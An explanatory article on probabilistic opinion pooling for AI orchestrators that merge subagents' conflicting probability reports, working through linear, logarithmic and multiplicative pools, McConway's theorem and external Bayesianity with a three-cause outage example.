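# How an AI orchestrator should combine its subagents' conflicting probabilities

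## What an orchestrator has to merge

An AI orchestrator is a program or model that assigns work to other AI agents, called subagents, and combines their outputs into one answer or decision. Anthropic's developer guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends this arrangement as the starting point for most uses. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, uses it. The main agent writes and edits code itself, and sends subagents to search a large codebase or look into side questions. Each subagent has its own context window (the text a model can take into account at once) and returns only a summary of what it found. An orchestrator can also be a script rather than a language model. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes scripts that run many subagents and check their results against one another.

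Often the subagents' tasks are separate. In a code review, one subagent checks security and another checks style, and the orchestrator only has to assemble their findings. Merging is harder when several subagents give conflicting answers to the same question. If those answers are probabilities, the orchestrator needs a pooling rule, a function that turns several probability distributions over the same outcomes into one. Statisticians and philosophers studied such rules for panels of human experts long before AI agents existed. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, mention climate panels, juries and statisticians with different starting assumptions, and observe that even mild disagreement makes the choice of rule non-trivial.

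### An outage with three possible causes

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that orchestrators should keep explicit probabilities and revise them as subagents report. In one of their examples, a production system has failed for exactly one of three reasons: a memory leak (the program keeps claiming memory until none is left), a race condition (two processes access the same data in an order that causes an error) or an upstream API change (an outside service has changed the interface the system depends on).

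AI agents already do this kind of work. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm sent to an Amazon team. Within fourteen minutes, an agent had narrowed the cause to a production bug or a capacity change, and it left the engineer on call to choose between them. *SuperDRI* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues) describes a system, built from the records of more than 1,300 incidents, that Microsoft uses to diagnose failures in its cloud databases.

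Suppose that two subagents investigate the outage. Agent A reads the logs and agent B reviews how the service behaved over the preceding hours. Their reports, with the causes in the order memory leak, race condition, API change, are:

- Agent A: (0.5, 0.4, 0.1)
- Agent B: (0.5, 0.1, 0.4)

Each agent reports a probability distribution over a list of mutually exclusive outcomes. Every outcome gets a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers sum to 1. The probability of a broader event is the sum of the probabilities of the outcomes it contains, so both agents give 0.5 to "something other than a memory leak".

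For pooling, a subagent's world model is a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of outcomes and so determines which outcomes depend on each other. Dietrich and List give the example of a climate panel with three yes-or-no questions: whether greenhouse gases exceed a threshold, whether exceeding it causes ice-free Arctic summers, and whether Arctic summers are ice-free. These allow eight combinations of answers, but one is contradictory (gases exceed the threshold, exceeding it causes ice-free summers, and yet the summers are not ice-free). A panelist's world model therefore consists of seven probabilities, which also reflect uncertainty about the causal law.

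A language model does not store a table like this, so an orchestrator can use either the distribution a subagent states when asked or one it infers from the subagent's messages. The model's next-word probabilities are a poor substitute because, as Papamarkou and colleagues point out, they can be sharply peaked while the answer to the task remains uncertain.

### Priors, likelihoods and Bayes' rule

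To see how agent A could arrive at its report, suppose it starts with a prior of 1/3 for each of the three causes, treating them as equally likely before it looks at anything. A then finds in the logs that worker threads froze inside the service's own code. How much this finding matters depends on its probability under each cause, which is called a likelihood. Say that threads would freeze like this with probability 0.75 after a memory leak, 0.60 after a race condition and 0.15 after an API change. These likelihoods need not sum to 1, because each is conditional on a different cause.

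Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(cause | finding) = P(cause) × P(finding | cause) / P(finding)

The vertical bar means "given". To calculate the result, one multiplies each prior by its likelihood and then rescales. The products are 1/3 × 0.75 = 0.25 for the memory leak, 0.20 for the race condition, and 0.05 for the API change. Dividing each by their sum, P(finding) = 0.50, gives agent A's report of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), which statisticians call the posterior. Agent B starts from the same prior and finds that the service slowed down steadily over several hours. If the likelihoods of that finding are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.60, B's posterior is (0.5, 0.1, 0.4).

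An orchestrator with both findings could apply Bayes' rule to the pair. It would need the probability of seeing both under each cause. The simplest assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the cause is fixed, knowing one finding does not change the probability of the other, so the likelihoods multiply. The findings can still be related when the cause is unknown. *Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich, 2008) gives the example of two jurors who each notice something suspicious in the defendant's behavior. One observation makes the other more likely, but only because both point to guilt, so the link may disappear once guilt or innocence is given.

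Under conditional independence, the combined likelihoods are 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 for the memory leak and 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09 for each of the other causes. With equal priors, the memory leak has a probability of 0.5625 / 0.7425, or 0.758. This is higher than the 50% each agent gave it alone because only a memory leak fits both pieces of evidence. The frozen threads count heavily against an API change, and the slow decline counts heavily against a race condition.

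Conditional independence is a strong assumption for AI agents. Papamarkou and colleagues note that repeated messages from one model share prompts and internal states, and that different agents may use the same retrieval pipeline. An error in anything they share shows up in several reports.

### Three pools

The orchestrator usually has only the reports. Write A(c) and B(c) for the probabilities that the two agents give to cause c.

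The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average, w·A(c) + (1 − w)·B(c), where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. With equal weights, the memory leak gets (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.50, the race condition gets (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25, and the API change also gets 0.25. Unequal weights let an orchestrator favor the better-informed agent. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. Equal weights give 50%. If the most optimistic epidemiologist gets a weight of only one fifth because she does not work on polio directly, and the other two get two fifths each, the average drops to 46%.

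The logarithmic pool, also known as the geometric pool, replaces the arithmetic average with a geometric one. It computes A(c)^w × B(c)^(1−w) for each cause and then rescales. With equal weights, the value before rescaling is the square root of the product: √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 for the memory leak, √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2 for the race condition, and 0.2 again for the API change. These sum to 0.9, so the memory leak gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.556, even though both agents gave it 0.5. This happens because the geometric average of two unequal numbers is always below their arithmetic average, so the causes on which the agents disagree lose probability, and rescaling moves it to the cause on which they agree.

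The multiplicative pool takes the product without the root and divides it by the shared prior p(c) before rescaling: A(c) × B(c) / p(c). Dietrich derives the division from Bayes' rule. Each agent's posterior already contains the prior, so the product of two posteriors contains it twice, and the division removes one copy. (With n agents, the divisor is the prior to the power n − 1.) If the prior is uniform, dividing by it changes nothing after rescaling. The products are 0.25, 0.04 and 0.04, which sum to 0.33, so the memory leak gets 0.25/0.33 = 0.758. Bayes' rule gave the same figure from the findings themselves, but here the orchestrator gets it without seeing the frozen threads or the slow decline.

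| Pool, equal weights | Memory leak | Race condition | API change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Logarithmic | 0.556 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Multiplicative, uniform prior | 0.758 | 0.121 | 0.121 |

The result in the last row depends heavily on the assumed prior. Suppose instead that memory leaks had caused 80% of past outages, and that both agents started from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Their reports of 0.5 would then mean that each had found evidence against a leak. The formula gives 0.25/0.8 = 0.3125 for the leak and 0.04/0.1 = 0.4 for each alternative. After rescaling, the leak's probability is 28%, compared with 76% under the original prior.

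If a subagent gives a cause a probability of exactly zero, the multiplicative pool does too, and so does the logarithmic pool unless that subagent's weight is zero. The linear pool still gives the cause a positive probability if any other subagent with positive weight does. The names of the pools vary. Elkin and Pettigrew treat the logarithmic pool as a member of a wider multiplicative family, whose weights can have any positive sum.

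The gap between the pools can change what the orchestrator does. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest that the orchestrator might stop consulting agents once one hypothesis passes a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, an orchestrator using the multiplicative pool would end the investigation and start a repair for a memory leak. With either of the other two pools, it would consult another agent or a human.

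### Why the subagents disagree

Elkin and Pettigrew hold that no single strategy suits every occasion, largely because the same pair of reports can arise in different ways. The agents may have seen different evidence, started from different priors or connected the variables differently, or one of them may have made a mistake.

When the agents' evidence differs and does not overlap, there is a good case for multiplying. Dietrich asks what a group should believe if each member assigns 70% to a hypothesis based on private evidence. If everyone started at 50%, each has found evidence for the hypothesis, and the combined evidence should carry the group above 70%. If everyone started above 70%, each has found evidence against it, and the group should end up below 70%. Weighted averaging can't produce either result, because every weighted average of 70% and 70% is 70%. If the evidence overlaps so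 much that one agent has seen everything the others saw and more, the orchestrator may as well adopt that agent's report. Elkin and Pettigrew make this point about the head of an intelligence organization who reads every officer's reports.

Suppose instead that A and B have different priors. They read the same logs and attach the same likelihoods to them, but run on different underlying models, one of which starts with a higher probability for race conditions. Multiplying their reports would count the logs twice. For example, if two copies of agent A read the same log and both report (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the multiplicative pool with a uniform prior returns (0.595, 0.381, 0.024). The probability of an API change falls by about three quarters with no new evidence. The linear and logarithmic pools return the report unchanged. For agents with identical information, Dietrich and List favor the logarithmic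 pool. They defend the linear pool mainly as a fair representation of the members' opinions, which matters less when the members are programs and the aim is to find the fault. An orchestrator with records of past outages could also replace the agents' priors with observed frequencies, which Papamarkou and colleagues suggest as a starting point for the orchestrator's own beliefs.

Agents can give the same probability for each event and still disagree about how the events are related. Suppose two agents each give 0.5 to a memory leak and 0.5 to the event that a restart restores service. One thinks a restart works exactly when a leak was the cause, so it gives 0.5 to both being true. The other thinks the two are unrelated, so it gives the combination 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An orchestrator that collects only the single probabilities will find no disagreement. If someone then restarts the service and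 it recovers, the first agent becomes certain of a leak, while the second stays at 50%. If the orchestrator had averaged their joint distributions beforehand, it would now put the probability of a leak at 75%, which reflects neither agent's account of what a restart does. It would probably do better to find out which account is right.

A formula for combining probabilities helps least when the disagreement comes from a simple mistake. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which five friends split a restaurant bill equally. One works out in her head that each owes $43, and another gets $45. They used the same bill and the same method, so at least one made a mistake. Averaging the amounts gives $44, which neither calculation supports. Pooling their probabilities keeps both answers as possibilities but does not find the mistake, whereas redoing the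 calculation would. An orchestrator faces the same problem when a subagent misreads a timestamp in a log.

### Consistency requirements and other ways to settle a conflict

The orchestrator often cannot tell which of these is at work, so theorists have also judged pooling rules by whether they give the same answer when the steps come in a different order. A rule satisfies marginalization if merging the three-way reports and then lumping the race condition and the API change together as "not a leak" gives the same result as lumping first and merging afterwards. It satisfies external Bayesianity if, when a new fact reaches everyone, the result is the same whether each agent updates before the merger or the orchestrator updates the merged distribution. A third property, independence preservation, requires that if every agent holds that two events are independent, the merged distribution also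 treats them as independent. Under mild conditions, only a dictatorial rule, which always returns the same agent's distribution, meets all three.

An orchestrator can also combine reports without a formula. In debate, the agents read one another's answers or arguments and revise their own before a final vote or merge. Anthropic recommends teams of agents for this kind of debugging, where teammates test competing theories and challenge each other's findings. In arbitration, one model or program reads the agents' outputs and decides the final answer. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a related arrangement, in which named agents coordinate on a shared message board and a verifier checks their work. Both procedures can use the reasons behind a report as well as its numbers, so they might catch the misread timestamp.

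## Marginalization and the case for averaging

In the outage example, agents A and B each gave the memory leak a probability of 0.5, and the logarithmic pool raised it to 0.556. Suppose the orchestrator had instead asked only whether the cause was a memory leak or something else. Both agents would have answered 0.5 for each, and the same pool would have returned 0.5 for the leak. The agents' beliefs are the same in both cases. The results differ only because the orchestrator listed the other causes separately in the first case and grouped them together in the second.

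### The same answer however the causes are listed

Marginalization excludes discrepancies of this kind. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) defines it for an arbitrary event E: merging the full distributions and then adding up the outcomes in E must give the same number as adding first and merging only the totals. For a pooling rule F, this means:

F(P₁, …, Pₙ)(E) = F_E(P₁(E), …, Pₙ(E))

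Here P₁ to Pₙ are the agents' distributions, and F_E is the rule for the two-way question "E or not E".

The linear pool passes this test because adding and averaging can happen in either order. The logarithmic pool fails because it rescales, and the amount of rescaling depends on how far the agents disagree about the other causes. If A reported (0.5, 0.49, 0.01) and B reported (0.5, 0.01, 0.49), the logarithmic pool would put the leak at 0.78 over three causes but at 0.5 over "leak or not". With a threshold of 0.7, only the first result would start a repair. Elkin and Pettigrew give an example with a smaller effect, in which two forecasters each give a 50% chance of a dry day but disagree about whether rain would be heavy or light. The logarithmic pool makes the chance of a dry day 51.5% if the list separates heavy from light rain, and 50% if it doesn't.

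The right-hand side of the formula uses only the agents' probabilities for E. Marginalization therefore amounts to event-by-event pooling, in which the merged probability of an event depends only on the reported probabilities of that event. Elkin and Pettigrew find this natural because a group's probability that a coin lands heads should not depend on what its members think about global temperatures. So far, the merging function may still differ from one event to another.

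Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, add two practical reasons. Combining probabilities one event at a time takes less information and computation. It also prevents some forms of agenda manipulation, where whoever sets the questions shifts the probability of one event by adding or removing others. With AI agents, this could easily happen by accident, since one version of a prompt might list ten kinds of software bug and the next might list only "software bug".

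### McConway's theorem

In 1981 the statistician Kevin McConway proved that very few rules have this property. The theorem has four conditions:

- The rule accepts every combination of coherent distributions and always returns a coherent one.
- There are at least three possible outcomes.
- The rule satisfies marginalization.
- If every agent gives an event a probability of zero, so does the merged distribution. This is known as zero preservation.

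Under these conditions, the rule must be a linear pool whose weights are non-negative, sum to 1, and are the same for every event and every set of reports. An orchestrator that gives extra weight to whichever agent is most confident in each case doesn't meet this requirement, because its weights change with the reports. Its answers will therefore depend on how it lists the causes.

With three outcomes, the median, a common way to limit the influence of outliers, can be coherent or satisfy marginalization, but not both. If three agents report (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the median for each cause is 0.1, so the medians sum to only 0.3 and aren't coherent. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives each cause 1/3. But if the orchestrator asks only "leak or not", the median for a leak is 0.1, so the rescaled median violates marginalization.

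The proof starts from marginalization, by which each event has a function that takes the list of reported probabilities x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns the merged one. All events share the same function. To see why, suppose every agent gives the race condition a probability of zero. Each agent then gives "leak or race condition" the same probability as a leak alone. By zero preservation, the merged probability of a race condition is also zero, so the merged probabilities of "leak or race condition" and of a leak are equal. This holds for any x, so these two events have the same function. If the leak has probability zero instead, the same argument shows that "leak or race condition" and a race condition have the same function. The other pairs follow in the same way, and we can call the common function D.

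Now let the agents give x to the leak and y to the race condition. Each agent's probability for "leak or race condition" is the sum of the two, and the merged probabilities must add up in the same way:

D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y)

This is Cauchy's functional equation, and it holds for all x and y that leave no agent's total above 1. The API change doesn't appear in the equation, but the proof needs a third outcome to take up the probability left over from the other two. With only two outcomes, y is always 1 − x, and coherence requires only that D(x) + D(1 − x) = 1. The median of three reports satisfies this, as do many other rules.

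For two agents, the equation gives D(x₁, x₂) = D(x₁, 0) + D(0, x₂), so the merged probability is the sum of a separate contribution f from each agent. Each contribution satisfies Cauchy's equation, f(s + t) = f(s) + f(t), so f(1/2) is half of f(1), f(1/3) is a third of it, and so on for every fraction. Since f is never negative, it also never decreases, so its values at the fractions determine all the values in between. This rules out the irregular solutions that Cauchy's equation otherwise allows and leaves f(x) = w·x for some weight w. The weights sum to 1 because the merged probability must be 1 when every agent assigns probability 1.

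Several people reached this result from slightly different starting points. János Aczél and Carl Wagner showed in 1980 that weighted averages are the only rules that work event by event and preserve unanimous probabilities. Wagner's 1982 paper, *Allocation, Lehrer models, and the consensus of probabilities*, lists McConway's article as forthcoming. Bradley (2007), in *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation*, credits Wagner's paper with the version for any list of exclusive possibilities. The argument uses only non-negative numbers with a fixed total, so it would also apply to a committee dividing a budget among three or more projects.

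In *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) give what they believe is the first proof for continuous quantities, such as the number of minutes until service recovers. They also confirm that unanimity can replace zero preservation. For merging classifications, *Continuous Classification Aggregation* (2025) shows that independence, the preservation of unanimous zeros and a condition called optimality together again leave only weighted arithmetic means.

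Without zero preservation, the rule can mix a fixed distribution Q, chosen in advance, into the weighted sum of the reports, as Genest (1984) showed in *Pooling operators with the marginalization property*. Koliander and colleagues suggest interpreting such a distribution as the opinion of whoever does the merging. An orchestrator could use past frequencies. If memory leaks caused 80% of past outages and the other two causes 10% each, it might give these frequencies a weight of 0.2 and agents A and B 0.4 each. The leak then gets 0.56, however the orchestrator lists the alternatives. A cause that both agents rule out still gets 0.02, which violates zero preservation but is sensible if subagents sometimes rule out the true cause. Genest's formula also allows some negative weights, which make a cause less probable when an agent's report for it rises. Koliander and colleagues show that negative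 weights are impossible for densities, because some sets of reports would produce negative values.

### When the orchestrator asks only some questions

McConway's theorem assumes that the rule covers every event one can build from the outcomes with "and" and "or". An orchestrator usually needs probabilities for far fewer events. It may need the probability that a leak caused the outage and the probability that a restart will restore service, but not the probability that at least one of these is true. Dietrich and List study more general sets of events, called agendas, which need only contain the negation of each of their members.

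Event-by-event pooling is easier to defend when the agenda is smaller. In Dietrich and List's example, a panel gives probabilities for a blizzard and for an interest-rate increase. Pooling the probability of "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase" event by event would mean ignoring the panel's views on blizzards and on interest rates, which would be odd. This objection doesn't apply if the combined event isn't on the agenda.

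But the theorem also becomes weaker, because its proof depends on logical connections between events. Two logically unrelated events can have any pair of probabilities without contradiction, so an orchestrator could average the reports on one and take the median on the other. Whether averaging is still the only option depends partly on how much agreement the rule has to preserve. Ordinary consensus preservation requires an event to stay certain if every agent reports it as certain. Consensus compatibility is stricter because it also covers beliefs that the agents may hold but have not reported. For example, suppose each agent gives probability 1/3 to each of three faults that can occur together. Each agent could be certain that at least one fault is present, since the three probabilities sum to 1. If a rule lowered each probability to 0.2, the probability of at least one fault could be no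 higher than 0.6, which would contradict a certainty that all the agents might share.

Dietrich and List's theorems give these results for four agendas, each including the negations of the events in it:

| What the orchestrator asks | Under ordinary consensus preservation | Under consensus compatibility |
|---|---|---|
| Which of three exclusive causes is at work | Only averaging | Only averaging |
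| Is CO2 above a threshold, would that make Arctic summers ice-free, and are they ice-free? | Other rules possible | Only averaging |
| Three logically unrelated yes-or-no questions | Other rules possible | Only averaging |
| Will service recover within one hour, two hours, four hours? | Other rules possible | Other rules possible |

Neither requirement applies to the deadlines, because each event entails the next. One of Dietrich and List's constructions squares the weighted average for every event in such a chain. If the averages are 0.6 for one hour and 0.8 for two, the merged probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64. These still rise with the deadline, so they are coherent.

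Dietrich and List defend consensus compatibility as a precaution against overruling unreported beliefs. An orchestrator can usually ask a follow-up question instead, so the ordinary requirement seems enough. If so, the orchestrator can use something other than an average for logically unrelated questions, but when choosing among three or more exclusive causes it must average to satisfy both marginalization and zero preservation.

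This work also supports asking agents for probabilities instead of verdicts. If three agents each name a different cause, a majority rejects each of the leak, the race condition and the API change, although one of the three must be the cause. Dietrich and List show that the conditions that lead to averaging for probabilities lead to dictatorship for yes-or-no judgments. A weighted average of zeros and ones is guaranteed to be a zero or a one only if a single agent has all the weight.

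A compromise is to keep the full set of events but pool only the basic ones event by event. Dietrich and List call these basic events premises in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (2017). In the outage, the orchestrator would first merge the reports on a leak and on the success of a restart. It would then estimate how strongly the two depend on each other and derive the probability of both. With enough logical connections between the premises, averaging is again the only rule for them, but the probability of a compound event can now depend on the agents' probabilities for its parts.

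### What event-by-event pooling ignores

Averaging cannot raise the combined probability above the highest one reported, as the group whose members all reported 70% showed. Suppose two subagents start from even odds and each conclude, from conditionally independent findings, that the probability of a leak is 0.8. Bayes' rule gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94, while every linear pool gives 0.8. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a case from David Christensen in which a doctor is 97% confident about the dosage of a drug and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, although learning that a colleague agrees should surely raise it.

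By McConway's theorem, no rule for three or more outcomes can satisfy marginalization, preserve zeros and still reinforce. The outage example shows the conflict. With a uniform prior over the three causes, the multiplicative pool gave the leak a probability of 0.758, matching Bayes' rule. If we combine the other two causes into one outcome, the prior is 1/3 for a leak and 2/3 for everything else, and both agents report (0.5, 0.5). The multiplicative pool then divides 0.25, the product of the two reports, by 1/3 for the leak and by 2/3 for everything else. After rescaling, the leak gets only 0.667.

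So the multiplicative pool also violates marginalization, but here the longer list gives the better answer. Each agent's evidence counts against a different alternative, and that information is lost when both report only "not a leak: 0.5". Dietrich and List warn that agreement on a compound event can be spurious, with no agreement on what lies behind it, and the two agents' shared 0.5 for "something else" is an example. When subagents have separate evidence, the merged probability of one cause should depend on the probabilities they assign to the others. Even the logarithmic pool's 0.556 is closer to the right answer than the average is.

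An orchestrator could average the probabilities and then extremize the result, or push it away from 50%. But with three or more outcomes, this violates marginalization again.

The rest of a distribution can also reveal how reliable an agent is. In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013) imagine a man who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California and, as a check, whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. One professor gives New Jersey 85% and is certain that Nixon is human. The other gives New Jersey 90% and is certain that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Someone who saw only the answers about residence might weight the professors equally, but would ignore the second after seeing the other answers. Kyburg and Pittarelli concede that people who believe in extraterrestrials may be good at keeping track of celebrities they take to be extraterrestrials.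 An orchestrator could run a similar check by listing a cause that cannot apply, such as the failure of a database the service doesn't use.

This objection is easier to meet than the one about reinforcement, but the orchestrator has to keep the trap question separate from the question it wants answered. If it uses the trap question only to set the weights, and merges the remaining answers with those weights, the result no longer depends on how it groups the real causes.

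Bradley objects to treating the reports as fixed inputs. A rational agent takes all its evidence into account, including the reports of any agents it regards as authorities on the question. Publishing the reports should therefore change them, which creates a new pooling problem. Morris DeGroot, and separately Keith Lehrer and Wagner, modeled this process as repeated averaging. In Bradley's example, three people start at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15. The first gives these reports weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and moves to 0.14. In a broad class of cases, repeated rounds lead to a consensus that is a weighted average of the original reports. Bradley nevertheless rejects the model as an account of rational belief revision. The objection to fixed inputs is weaker for subagents that never see one another's work, but the orchestrator sees all of it and has the same reason to ask what each report is evidence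 for.

### Where averaging is exactly right

Elkin and Pettigrew offer a general defense of staying within the range of the reports. In studies of collective intelligence, groups often bracket the truth, with some members too high and others too low. This makes sense for estimates of a quantity, such as the number of minutes until recovery. It is less convincing for a single event, because an outcome counted as 1 or 0 never lies between reports of 0.8 and 0.9.

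The case for averaging is stronger when the agents share their evidence, like the two copies of agent A that read the same log, because reinforcement would count that evidence twice.

Averaging is exactly right when the subagents work from rival assumptions and only one of these can be true. Suppose the server logs record times without a time zone. One subagent reads them as Greenwich time and puts the probability of a leak at 0.9, while another reads them as local time and puts it at 0.3. If the orchestrator thinks Greenwich time is twice as likely, the law of total probability gives 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7. Koliander and colleagues point out that this has the same form as the linear pool, with each weight equal to the probability that the corresponding model is correct. Multiplying the two reports, with even prior odds, would give 0.79, but that treats both readings as if they could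 be true at once. If both readings led to 0.8, the answer would be 0.8, because agreement between two analyses adds no evidence when one of them rests on a false assumption.

The same example shows that the orchestrator's weights should reflect how probable each reading is, which may have little to do with how capable each subagent is. The weights also have to change when a new finding favors one reading over the other, which is why a linear pool with fixed weights fails external Bayesianity.

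## External Bayesianity, the logarithmic pool and the clash with marginalization

While agents A and B are still working on the outage, a new log entry that everyone can read shows that the outside service did not change, which rules out the API change. The orchestrator can pass the entry to the agents, let each of them update, and merge the new reports. Or it can merge the old reports first and then update the merged distribution.

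With an equal-weight average, the probability of a memory leak depends on whether the third cause, the API change, is ruled out before or after merging. Agent A reported (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), so ruling out the API change raises its probability of a leak to 0.5/0.9 = 0.556. Agent B reported (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), so its probability rises to 0.5/0.6 = 0.833. The average of the two is 0.694. If the orchestrator merges first, it gets (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and ruling out the API change then raises the probability of a leak to 0.5/0.75 = 0.667. The logarithmic pool gives 0.714 in both orders.

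A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if the order never matters in this way. For a rule F, the requirement is:

F(P₁ᴸ, …, Pₙᴸ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)ᴸ

L gives the likelihood of the new finding under each cause, and the superscript means "after updating on L by Bayes' rule". In the example, L is 1 for the leak and the race condition and 0 for the API change. The same L appears everywhere because all the agents see the same finding and interpret it the same way.

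The statistician Albert Madansky proposed the property in 1964. According to the summary of RAND's *Externally Bayesian Groups*, the name means that the group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian.

### Why the order should not matter

The average fails because it leaves out how probable each agent had considered the entry. A had given "not an API change" a probability of 0.9, and B had given it 0.6. When the orchestrator merges first and then applies Bayes' rule, the agents' weights shift in proportion to these probabilities, from 0.5 each to 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The result is 0.6 × 0.556 + 0.4 × 0.833 = 0.667. When the agents update first, the weights stay at 0.5.

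The gap here is small, but it can be large enough to reverse a diagnosis. Suppose A reports (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and B reports (0.19, 0.01, 0.8). If the entry arrives before the merger, the average gives the leak 0.53 and the race condition 0.47. If it arrives afterwards, the leak gets 0.26 and the race condition 0.74. The orchestrator would start a different repair depending on whether the entry came a few seconds early or late, although the evidence is the same in both cases. Subagents that run in parallel finish at unpredictable times, so this could easily happen.

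Dietrich and List point out that a person who controls a relevant piece of information could also exploit the order, steering the group by choosing when to disclose it, perhaps with good intentions.

Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, adds a betting argument. Suppose an orchestrator that averages will buy and sell bets at its own probabilities. Before the entry arrives, it sells a ticket for 66.7 cents that pays $1 if the cause is a leak and is refunded if the cause is an API change. If the entry rules out an API change, the agents update and the orchestrator buys the ticket back for 69.4 cents, losing 2.8 cents whether or not the cause is a leak. If the cause is an API change, it refunds the ticket and breaks even, but an opponent can add a small side bet that makes it lose in that case too.

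An orchestrator could avoid the inconsistency by always letting the agents update before it merges their distributions, but it would then have to call every agent again after each shared finding. With an externally Bayesian rule, it can update the merged distribution itself and get the same result, provided the agents would have applied Bayes' rule correctly.

### How the logarithmic pool passes

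The logarithmic pool multiplies powers of the agents' reports, A and B, and Bayes' rule multiplies each report by the likelihood L of the finding. If both agents update first, the pool computes (A × L)^w × (B × L)^(1−w) for each cause. This equals A^w × B^(1−w) × L, because the two powers of L add up to 1. Pooling first and then multiplying by L gives the same expression, so both orders give the same probabilities after rescaling. If the weights summed to 2, the pool would count the finding twice when the agents update first.

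The same thing happens with continuous quantities. *LLM-Prior* (Huang, 2025) proposes the logarithmic pool for merging prior distributions that language models generate from written descriptions. In one of its tasks, one agent suspects that a coin favors heads and another suspects that it favors tails. Each agent's belief about the coin's bias is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters work roughly like counts of earlier heads and tails. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool averages the two agents' counts. If the coin then lands heads eight times and tails twice, pooling before or after the flips gives the same result, because adding 8 and 2 to each agent's counts also adds 8 and 2 to the average.

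Agents may disagree about how much a finding matters. If A thinks the entry has probability 0.25 under an API change and B thinks 0.04, no single likelihood L fits both. Koliander and colleagues prove that the logarithmic pool can still handle this case. The orchestrator merges the likelihoods the same way it merges the reports, here √(0.25 × 0.04) = 0.1, and updates the merged distribution with the result. The merged likelihood does not depend on what the agents believed beforehand.

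Evidence can also be too vague for anyone to state its likelihoods. A damaged log entry, for example, might make an API change less credible without settling the matter. Agents can then update by Jeffrey conditioning, which changes the probability of one event and keeps the proportions within each alternative. *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity* (Wagner, 2010) proves that a pooling rule for discrete distributions is externally Bayesian exactly when pooling before or after such an update gives the same result, provided the orchestrator describes the evidence by how much it changes the odds. The order can matter if the orchestrator specifies the new probability instead. Suppose it tells both agents to set the API change to 0.5. A then has (0.278, 0.222, 0.5) and B has (0.417, 0.083, 0.5), but their logarithmic pool puts the API change at 0.512 instead of 0.5. An orchestrator that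 sends out uncertain evidence should therefore say "this makes an API change four times less likely relative to the other causes" and let each agent work out its new probability.

### Is it the only externally Bayesian rule?

Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proves that the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian rule "under certain regularity conditions". Huang and others claim uniqueness without stating these conditions. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described all externally Bayesian rules and gave conditions that single out the geometric average.

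The main condition is that the merged value for an outcome depends only on the probabilities that the agents report for that outcome, apart from the final rescaling. Koliander and colleagues show that only logarithmic pools with weights that sum to 1 satisfy both this condition and external Bayesianity. If the formula may differ from one outcome to another, the result also requires that the rule preserve unanimous reports. Otherwise the orchestrator could multiply the pool by a fixed factor for each cause. Doubling the value for memory leaks before rescaling, perhaps because they are common, would keep the rule externally Bayesian. But if both agents reported (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the merged probability of a leak would be 0.667 rather than 0.5.

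Roche (2019), in *Composite Bayesian inference*, gives a rule that is externally Bayesian without being a logarithmic pool. It merges the agents' odds of each outcome against a reference outcome, with weights that can differ by outcome. Suppose the memory leak is the reference, A is the expert on race conditions and B is the expert on API changes. In the extreme case, A alone sets the odds of a race condition against a leak, which are 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and B alone sets the odds of an API change against a leak, which are also 0.8. The merged probability of a leak is then 1/(1 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 0.385.

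Now the log entry rules out the API change. If the orchestrator has already merged, the probability of a leak rises to 1/1.8 = 0.556. If the agents update first, A's odds of a race condition against a leak are still 0.8, because rescaling multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and the merged probability of a leak is again 0.556. The rule violates the condition of Genest and colleagues because the merged value for a race condition also depends on what A reports for a leak. It also lets an orchestrator weight agents by their expertise on each cause, which a linear pool can't do.

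Dietrich and List explain that the weights can depend on the reports without violating external Bayesianity, as long as the weights are the same for any two sets of reports when shared evidence could turn one set into the other. A rule that favors the most confident agent doesn't meet this condition, since shared evidence changes how confident each agent is. They consider the conditions that exclude all the alternatives technical and "arguably not independently compelling".

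The classic theorems assume that no agent ever reports a probability of zero. Dietrich drops this assumption and requires only that small changes in the reports never make the merged distribution jump, and that the merged distribution is uniform if every agent's is. The only externally Bayesian rules that meet these conditions are the logarithmic pools with weights that sum to 1. Roche's rule fails the first condition because it divides by the probability of the reference outcome. As A's and B's probabilities for a leak both approach zero, the merged odds between the other two causes depend on which agent's probability falls faster, so no choice of value at zero can prevent a jump.

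In practice, the logarithmic pool is the simplest externally Bayesian rule and the natural default. Roche's rule might be preferable when the orchestrator has information about which agent is good at which kind of fault, provided that no agent assigns the reference outcome zero probability.

### The clash with marginalization

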